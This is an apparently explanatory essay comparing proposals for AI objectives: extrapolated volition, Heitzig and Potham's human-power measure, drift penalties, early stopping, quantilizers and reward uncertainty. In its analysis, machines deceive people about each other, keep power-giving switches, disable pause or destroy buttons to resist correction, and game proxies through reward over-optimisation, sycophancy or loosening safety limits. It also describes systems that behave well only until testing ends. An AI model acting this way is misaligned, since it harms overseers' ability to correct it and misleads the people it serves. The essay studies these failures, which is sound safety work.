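To calculate this, the machine would need models of billions of minds and how they influence each other, but the models must not be so detailed that they become conscious people. Yudkowsky thought an approximation might be enough. For example, the machine might calculate a 99% probability that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposal.

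Nobody can say what world would result. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, rather than a machine that optimised every detail of their lives. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He would also let the programmers switch the machine off before the final launch, but not steer it, and would allow them up to three attempts at a design.

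The judge would have a hard job, because a future that shocks the judge might still be good. Most American abolitionists of 1800, for example, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The programmers have no special role after the launch. A machine with a sound method would find and correct its own mistakes, but a machine with a flawed method would be using that method to look for them.

### Measuring one person's power

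*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that doesn't require information about what anyone wants. The machine has a model of the world and a list of goals that people might have, such as being in a particular place. It is designed to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of these goals. The idea is close to Sen and Nussbaum's capabilities.

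The machine takes one person and one possible goal, and estimates the probability v that she would achieve the goal if she tried. The estimate allows for her mistakes, her beliefs about other people and the machine's own behaviour. After doing this for every goal on the list, it calculates

power in bits = log₂(v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + …)

If she can get either of two outcomes with certainty, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so her power is 1 bit. With eight such outcomes, it would be 3 bits.

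Now suppose she can only choose which of two coins to toss. One coin leads to A or B, and the other to C or D. Each of her four possible goals has a 50% chance if she picks the right coin. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so her power is 0 bits, the same as if one outcome were certain whatever she did. If the formula didn't square the probabilities, the coins would score 1 bit, the same as the two certain options. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents, but they choose one above 1 so that the machine has an incentive to make outcomes more dependable.

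Power can be negative. If one of eight equally likely outcomes will happen whatever she does, the sum is 8 × 1/64 = ⅛, so her power is −3 bits.

### Combining everyone's power

In the 2025 version, each person adds a penalty of 2^(−power), which is 1 at 0 bits of power, ½ at 1 bit and ¼ at 2 bits. A lower total penalty gives a better score for that moment. The machine then adds up its scores over time, with slightly less weight on later moments.

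Suppose Ann and Bob have 1 bit each, so their penalties add up to 1. If the machine takes Ann's last bit, her penalty alone is 1. Bob's penalty can shrink toward zero but never reach it, so the total is above 1 however much he gains. The same is true if Bob starts with more than 1 bit.

This protection can fail when two people gain. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo have 1 bit each, for a total penalty of 1.5. If Ann falls to 0 bits while the others rise to 3, the total penalty drops to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general rule. With a penalty of 2^(−x × power), gains to others who have 1 bit each can't make up for the loss of one person's last bit unless more than 2^x − 1 of them gain. With x = 1, two people are enough. If eight billion people had 10 bits each, giving all of them one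 more bit would outweigh taking the last bit from seven million others.

If everyone had 1 bit, setting x to 33 would ensure that gains to everybody else alive could not outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. But the measure would then be almost the same as maximin. Raising one person from 1 bit to 1.1 would outweigh a fall from 10 bits to 3 for eight billion others.

With x = 1, trade-offs between people with many options are mild. The machine could take one of Ann's 100 certain options if it gave two more to Bob, who also has 100, or five more to someone who has 200. It would usually split a resource equally. But if a person's power in bits were the square of their share, the best way to divide one unit would be to give it all to one person.

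### When someone drops out of the sum

Neither paper's model has births or deaths. If people can leave the sum, the measure has a serious fault, because each person counted adds a penalty and removing one improves the score. Suppose Ann and Bob have 1 bit each, so each adds a penalty of ½ and the total is 1. If Bob dies and the machine stops counting him, the total falls to ½, which is lower than the machine could get it by helping him. An empty planet would have no penalty, which is the best possible score.

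The 2025 paper avoids this in its nearest example, where a person could take a pill that causes a permanent coma. A comatose person stays in the sum at 0 bits because she can still achieve one goal, staying alive. If she could otherwise achieve 100 goals, the machine would let her have the pill only if the chance of her taking it at each step was below about one in a million. Counting the dead at 0 bits too would raise Bob's penalty from ½ to 1, so the machine would have a reason to keep him alive.

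The score could still give a machine a reason to lower the birth rate. An axiom in the 2026 paper requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves the score unchanged. Less power always means a larger penalty, so adding anyone else makes the score worse, unless that person adds enough to other people's power. Averaging the penalties would stop a typical birth from making the score worse. But if the average excluded the dead, the machine could improve it by killing the least powerful people.

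Heitzig and Potham say only that questions about population ethics and who counts as human might arise in very large contexts. Their measure is incomplete for any machine powerful enough to affect who lives.

### What the machine would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the version for one person in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the green square he wanted to reach. The robot had no information about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. So a robot using this measure can learn to help a person without guessing his goal, at least when he needs a door opened. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment could not test how the robot would share power between people.

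They also worked out what an ideal machine would do in simple cases. It would make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can achieve more when they can predict it. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the machine in the 2025 model asks for confirmation twice before it acts. In the 2026 model, which also counts the delay that confirmations cause, it asks once.

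The machine would avoid overwhelming people with options, though perhaps not as much as they would like. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others. By this measure the best menu has 19 options, and she gets what she wants only 53% of the time, compared with 91% if she had three options.

The measure ignores what people actually want, so it can conflict with a wish that everyone shares. Suppose the machine can arrange one evening's entertainment for a village, either a concert that everybody would love or a choice of eight films that nobody wants to see. The concert gives each person 0 bits and the films give each person 3, so the machine would choose the films. If it could offer the concert as well as the films, it would, and the conflict would disappear.

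Ignoring actual wishes also means that the machine gains nothing by persuading people to want less. It can sometimes gain by deceiving them about each other, however. In one example, Ann and Bob each have a goal and must decide whether to cooperate:

| Who cooperates | Chance of reaching their goals |
|---|---|
| Both | 75% each |
| One | 33% for the one who cooperates, 100% for the other |
| Neither | 17% each |

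Each person does better by cooperating if the other won't, and by not cooperating if the other will. The machine gets its highest score by making each falsely believe that the other won't cooperate, because then both cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs to discourage this.

The list of possible goals is another weak point. If it counts every shade of paint as a separate goal, a prisoner who can paint his cell in any of 1,024 shades has 10 bits, while a free woman with 500 worthwhile options has about 9. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a list is open to distortion and manipulation. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but trivial differences between states would still count as much as important ones.

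The machine needs less information than it would for extrapolated volition, but it still has to predict what people with each possible goal would do, allowing for their mistakes, beliefs and social norms. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models that lead the machine to overestimate how much people can achieve.

The optimiser might also end up with more power than the people it serves. In one example, it opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world. It gives people the switches whose labels they can read. Most of the switches have labels only a robot can read, and it keeps those because handing them over would take time and help nobody.

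Correcting such a machine could be difficult. Suppose it has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. A working button gives a person slightly more power, but the machine can't help her once she has paused or destroyed it. It would usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. In the 2026 paper's example, she can achieve 100 goals with the machine's help and 90 without it. The machine also disables the pause button if it predicts that she will pause it in more than about one step in 11.

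The more she depends on the machine, the more readily it prevents pauses. By the same formulas, if the expected rate is one pause per 100 steps, the machine disables both buttons when she could achieve fewer than about 49 goals alone. The 2025 paper put that threshold at about 1 goal, which made the machine look much easier to stop.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares both proposals with two simpler objectives: total happiness (pleasure minus pain, added up over all minds) and the number of real paperclips.

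| Test | Extrapolated volition | Human power | Total happiness | Paperclip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best world | Unknown: nobody can calculate it yet | Mixed: dependable choices for a fixed list of people, but an empty planet if people can drop out | Fails: vast numbers of tiny minds with cheap pleasures | Fails: paperclips and no people |
| Manipulation | Mostly passes if the machine works from people's minds as they were at the start | Mixed: changing wants gains nothing, but false beliefs or a padded list of goals can help | Fails: the machine can stimulate brains directly | Passes, but only because people don't affect the score |
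| Unanimity | Mixed: follows considered agreement but can overrule present wishes | Fails for wishes, though it never ranks a loss of power for everyone as a gain | Fails: it can force on everyone a life they would all refuse | Fails |
| Inequality and population | Undecided: depends on what people would want | Mixed: favours equality but treats extra people as a loss | Fails for many: ignores inequality and leads to the Repugnant Conclusion | Fails: ignores people altogether |
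| Knowledge | Very hard: detailed models of every living mind | Hard: possible goals and how people would pursue them | Hard: how every experience feels | Easy: what counts as a paperclip |
| Correction | Mixed: people can stop it before launch, but later it must correct itself | Mixed: often allows a pause but usually prevents its own destruction | Fails: a maximiser would resist a change of goal | Fails for the same reason |

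## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect measure

A designer who has to use an imperfect measure can still choose how hard the machine optimises it. The route planner, for example, sent the driver past the school gate only when it searched every back street.

The electricity company's coding agent, which could reduce outages by loosening safety limits, makes a useful example. Suppose that it has three kinds of plan, with these invented figures:

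| Plan | How often the company's engineers choose it | Score for few outages | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 49.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Repair faulty equipment | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Loosen the safety limits | 0.01% | 2 | −10 |

The engineers average about 0.5 for both score and true utility. A machine that maximises the score always loosens the limits, so its true utility is −10. Always repairing the equipment would be best, but you can't tell that from the score alone.

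### A penalty for unusual behaviour

One option is to penalise the machine for departing from a baseline, some ordinary way of behaving that people already find acceptable. In chatbot training, the baseline is usually the original chatbot. In the version that Marklund and colleagues use, the machine maximises

λ × expected score − drift

where λ sets the optimisation pressure. To calculate the drift, divide each action's new probability by its baseline probability, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the machine's new behaviour. Copying the engineers exactly gives a drift of 0. Always repairing equipment gives 0.69, and always loosening the limits gives 9.21, because the engineers hardly ever do it.

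As with chatbots, the best behaviour multiplies each plan's baseline probability by e^(λ × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

| λ | Chance of repairs | Chance of loosening the limits | Average score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 94.9% | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 92.3% | 7.4% | 1.07 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 18.5% | 81.5% | 1.81 | −7.97 |
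| No limit | 0% | 100% | 2 | −10 |

True utility is highest when λ is about 3, but a rival company that set λ to 6 would have fewer outages and might win customers who didn't know about the safety limits.

The penalty also depends on a sound baseline. If the engineers already loosened the limits 5% of the time and repaired equipment 50% of the time, setting λ to 3 would raise the chance of loosening the limits to 66%.

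### Why some pressure can be better than none

Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about this penalty that they call "Goldilocks' Law". Their baseline is a random choice among the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world or people's wishes. They show that some proxy, combined with some λ above zero, does better on average than this baseline, even if the proxy can contain only a few bits of information about true utility, however small that limit is. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many plans and outcomes, and that the baseline plans sometimes differ in true utility, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

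The proof uses a proxy made of random noise plus a fraction of true utility small enough to keep the information within the limit. When λ rises slightly above zero, the machine shifts towards plans with higher scores. This raises average true utility, because the score includes some true utility and the noise doesn't systematically favour any plan.

The other half of the claim is that limited optimisation also beats maximum optimisation. This comes from their theorem on how many bits a safe objective needs. Under that theorem's assumptions, fully optimising a proxy with too few bits gives a worse outcome than the baseline.

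Neither theorem identifies the best λ or guarantees a large gain. Goldilocks' Law also establishes only that a suitable proxy exists. A proxy that ranked plans in exactly the wrong order would do harm at any optimisation pressure.

In the electricity example, the best λ depends on how often engineers loosen the limits. If they loosened them once in a million times instead of once in 10,000, the best λ would be about 5.4. A designer who wrongly assumed the lower rate and chose 5.4 would get a true utility of 0.53, hardly better than the engineers achieve without the machine.

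### Stopping early

A designer can also leave out the penalty and stop the optimisation partway. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far optimisation can safely go. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on these labels to serve as proxies.

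In one method, called best-of-n, a chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Picking from more answers raised the proxy's score, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. If d is the square root of the drift, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

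Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces them. Gao and his colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit values up to 60,000.

The drift for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers ranked by the proxy. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at 1 when n is about 147. It falls to 0.66 when n is 60,000 and to zero when n is 24 million.

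Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger chatbot did not overshoot sooner. Adding a drift penalty didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

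Direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which use no reward model, can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

The clearest sign that optimisation has gone too far is a training score that keeps rising while an independent measure stalls or falls. A company could collect new human ratings at regular intervals and look most closely at the highest-scoring answers, where the proxy's errors are likely to be concentrated. But if engineers repeatedly use the same independent measure to decide when to stop, it becomes another proxy. The measure also has to test for the fault that develops. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy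 when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

Stopping early can lose benefits when further optimisation would not have reduced the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) paired randomly generated true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids. In 19.3% of their experiments, true reward fell once optimisation pressure passed some level. In the rest, stopping early could only have lost benefits or made no difference.

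They also propose a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. The geometry of their model shows how such a rule can work. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in a space of possible behaviours. If the designer knows that the true reward's direction is within 30 degrees of the proxy's, then any change in behaviour within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is at most 90 degrees from the true one, so it can't reduce true reward. A machine that stops before making a change at a larger angle to the proxy avoids the fall, but it may miss changes that would have helped. The designer also needs a reliable limit on the angle between the two rewards, which is hard to get without knowing the true reward.

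Some failures may come without warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and then fail suddenly when stronger optimisation reaches very different outcomes. If the optimiser produces a system with aims of its own, that system may also behave well until testing is over.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that limits how much more likely any harmful action can become. Her "quantilizer" works like this:

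1. Choose a baseline that gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by the objective.
3. Keep the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction f of the baseline's probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

No action can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the baseline. If unmeasured side effects can only be harmful, the expected harm from them is therefore at most 1/f times the baseline's. When f is 1%, the limit is 100 times, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

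In the electricity example, the score overrates loosening the limits by 12, because it gives 2 to a plan worth −10. The engineers loosen them once in 10,000 times, so the score overrates their plans by 0.0012 on average. A 1% quantilizer loosens them 1% of the time and repairs equipment the other 99%. The score overrates its plans by 0.12 on average, 100 times as much as the engineers' plans, and its average true utility is 0.89. By comparison, the drift penalty with λ at 6 made loosening about 745 times as likely as under the baseline.

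The designer needs to know only that ordinary behaviour is safe enough on average, not which plans are dangerous. If c is the baseline's average overrating and r is the most the designer will accept, the fraction of plans kept, f, should be at least c/r. To hold the overrating below 0.06 here, the designer would keep at least the top 2%.

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted baseline and an estimate of c would come from. It also warns that lowering f can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly:

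| Fraction kept | Average score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 1.10 | −0.1 |
| 0.01% | 2.00 | −10 |

The limit on harm also limits discovery. If human scientists would think of a particular cure once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer based on their behaviour would find it at most once in ten million. A competitor using a maximiser might find it on the first attempt.

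MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 1% chance under the baseline, and causes harm only if all ten are taken. A person choosing each step independently from the baseline would complete the plan about once in 10^20 attempts. A machine that applied a 1% quantilizer separately at each step could complete it every time. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans again limits harm to at most 100 times its baseline probability, but the designer then needs a baseline for whole plans.

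A quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that are quantilizers. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will seldom hand its work to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the baseline.

Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee needs a limit on how much the objective can underrate actions. Without that limit, enormous unmeasured benefits from some ordinary actions could cancel enormous unmeasured harms from others. The baseline would then be safe on average, but the quantilizer might keep only the harmful actions.

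Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games by training them to imitate the human attempts that scored best on a proxy. In one game, the goal was to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three games, but imitating all the human attempts worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. In the hopping game, imitating the top 1% of attempts worked substantially better than imitating all of them.

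### Targets with a limit

The designer can also change the measure so that more is not always better. One way is to set an upper limit L and make the machine's objective the smaller of its score and L. Another is to set a healthy range for each level, with no penalty inside the range and a penalty equal to the square of the distance outside it. Squaring encourages balance, because one level that is 10 outside its range adds a penalty of 100, while two levels that are each 5 outside add a total of 50.

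If the electricity company caps the score at 1, repairing equipment and loosening the limits score the same. A machine that chooses between equally scored actions in proportion to how often the engineers take them would then loosen the limits only about once in 5,000 times. But if the company sets the cap at 1.5, loosening the limits scores higher again. The company therefore has to know roughly what score honest work can achieve.

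Target ranges suit quantities that can get too high, such as room temperature. They work much less well for lives saved, because a hospital machine that stopped counting at 1,000 patients would score no higher for saving another. A company that settles for "enough" may also lose business to a competitor that keeps optimising.

An agent with a modest target may still use extreme methods to reach it. MIRI discusses the concern that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result above some threshold, might build a maximiser because that is a very effective way to reach the threshold. A designer could limit the agent's resources and side effects, but those limits would also have to apply to anything the agent builds. The agent also has to follow the target in practice, which the language models in *BioBlue* often failed to do.

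### Holding the rest steady, or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for a proxy that omits some attributes that matter. The first requires the machine to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. If the proxy also values the included attributes correctly while the omitted ones stay fixed, every gain in the proxy score is an equal gain in true utility.

Even then, there may be no gain. The content recommendation system started with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, keeping the other two at 7 leaves no budget for improvement. If it instead includes revenue and well-being, the system can raise revenue to 5 and lower well-being to 5, which raises true utility from 16 to 18.

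This remedy is hard to apply because the machine has to avoid affecting many things, some of them unknown. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but this also discourages useful changes.

The second remedy lets people replace the proxy or switch the machine off at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee improvement under these conditions:

- The proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most true utility per unit of budget.
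- The machine wastes nothing, so it reduces an unmentioned attribute only to increase one in the proxy.
- The world changes slowly compared with the time between revisions.
- The machine does not interfere with people's ability to revise the proxy.

Revenue and engagement are the right measures for the content system to optimise at first, but people should stop the system once all four attributes reach 5. If they check too late, the whole gain may already be lost. If the system could destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.

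Each time people revise the proxy, they must also know which attributes matter most, including those, such as well-being, that the original proxy left out because they were too hard to measure. Frequent checks take time, so a company that makes them may fall behind one that doesn't.

With the remedies combined, the machine can reach the best possible state if the proxy always includes the attributes that add the most and the least to true utility per unit of budget, and the machine holds the rest fixed. In the content example, the machine first moves revenue and well-being to 5, then does the same with engagement and diversity, which brings true utility to its maximum of 20.

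### Uncertainty about the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine aim at what people want while remaining unsure what that is, and treat their choices as evidence about it. After each choice, the machine multiplies the probability of each hypothesis about what they want by how likely that choice would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

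Suppose the coding agent thinks the company is equally likely to care only about outages or to care about the safety limits as well. It then sees an engineer refuse to loosen a limit. If engineers would refuse 10% of the time under the first hypothesis and 90% of the time under the second, the probability of the second rises from 50% to 90%.

Uncertainty can also give the machine a reason to ask. Before it sees the refusal, loosening the limits is equally likely to be worth 2 or −10, so its expected value is −4. Repairing equipment is worth 1. If the machine asks first, it can loosen the limits when the limits don't matter and repair equipment when they do, for an expected value of 1.5. A machine that was certain that only outages mattered would expect no benefit from asking.

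Asking takes time, so a competitor whose machine doesn't ask can act sooner. People's choices are also imperfect evidence, because people make mistakes and a powerful machine could influence what they choose.

A more basic objection is that the agent's hypotheses about what people want may not include the true one. If none of them accounts for safety limits, the agent will treat the engineer's refusal as a mistake or as evidence of something else. It will also be confident that loosening the limits is good, so it will have no reason to ask.

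*Embedded Agency* gives an example of both the value of uncertainty and this danger. Suppose that true values are usually close to zero, and each option's score is its true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, and a score of −9 means 1. A machine that knows how the errors work will correctly choose the option with the lower score.

Now suppose the errors are really plus or minus 12, but the machine still assumes 10. From scores of 11 and −11, it infers true values of 1 and −1 and chooses the first option. That option is worse, because the true values are −1 and 1. More optimisation can make such mistakes more likely, because a thorough search finds the plans that look best under the machine's hypotheses, including plans that look good only because the hypotheses leave something out.

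A designer can make the machine more cautious by adding to the set of rewards it considers possible. Karwowski and colleagues derive a training method that makes the worst case across such a set as good as possible. This protects people only if the set includes the true reward. But if the set is so wide that every action looks terrible under some reward in it, a machine that considers only the worst case may have no reason to do anything useful.
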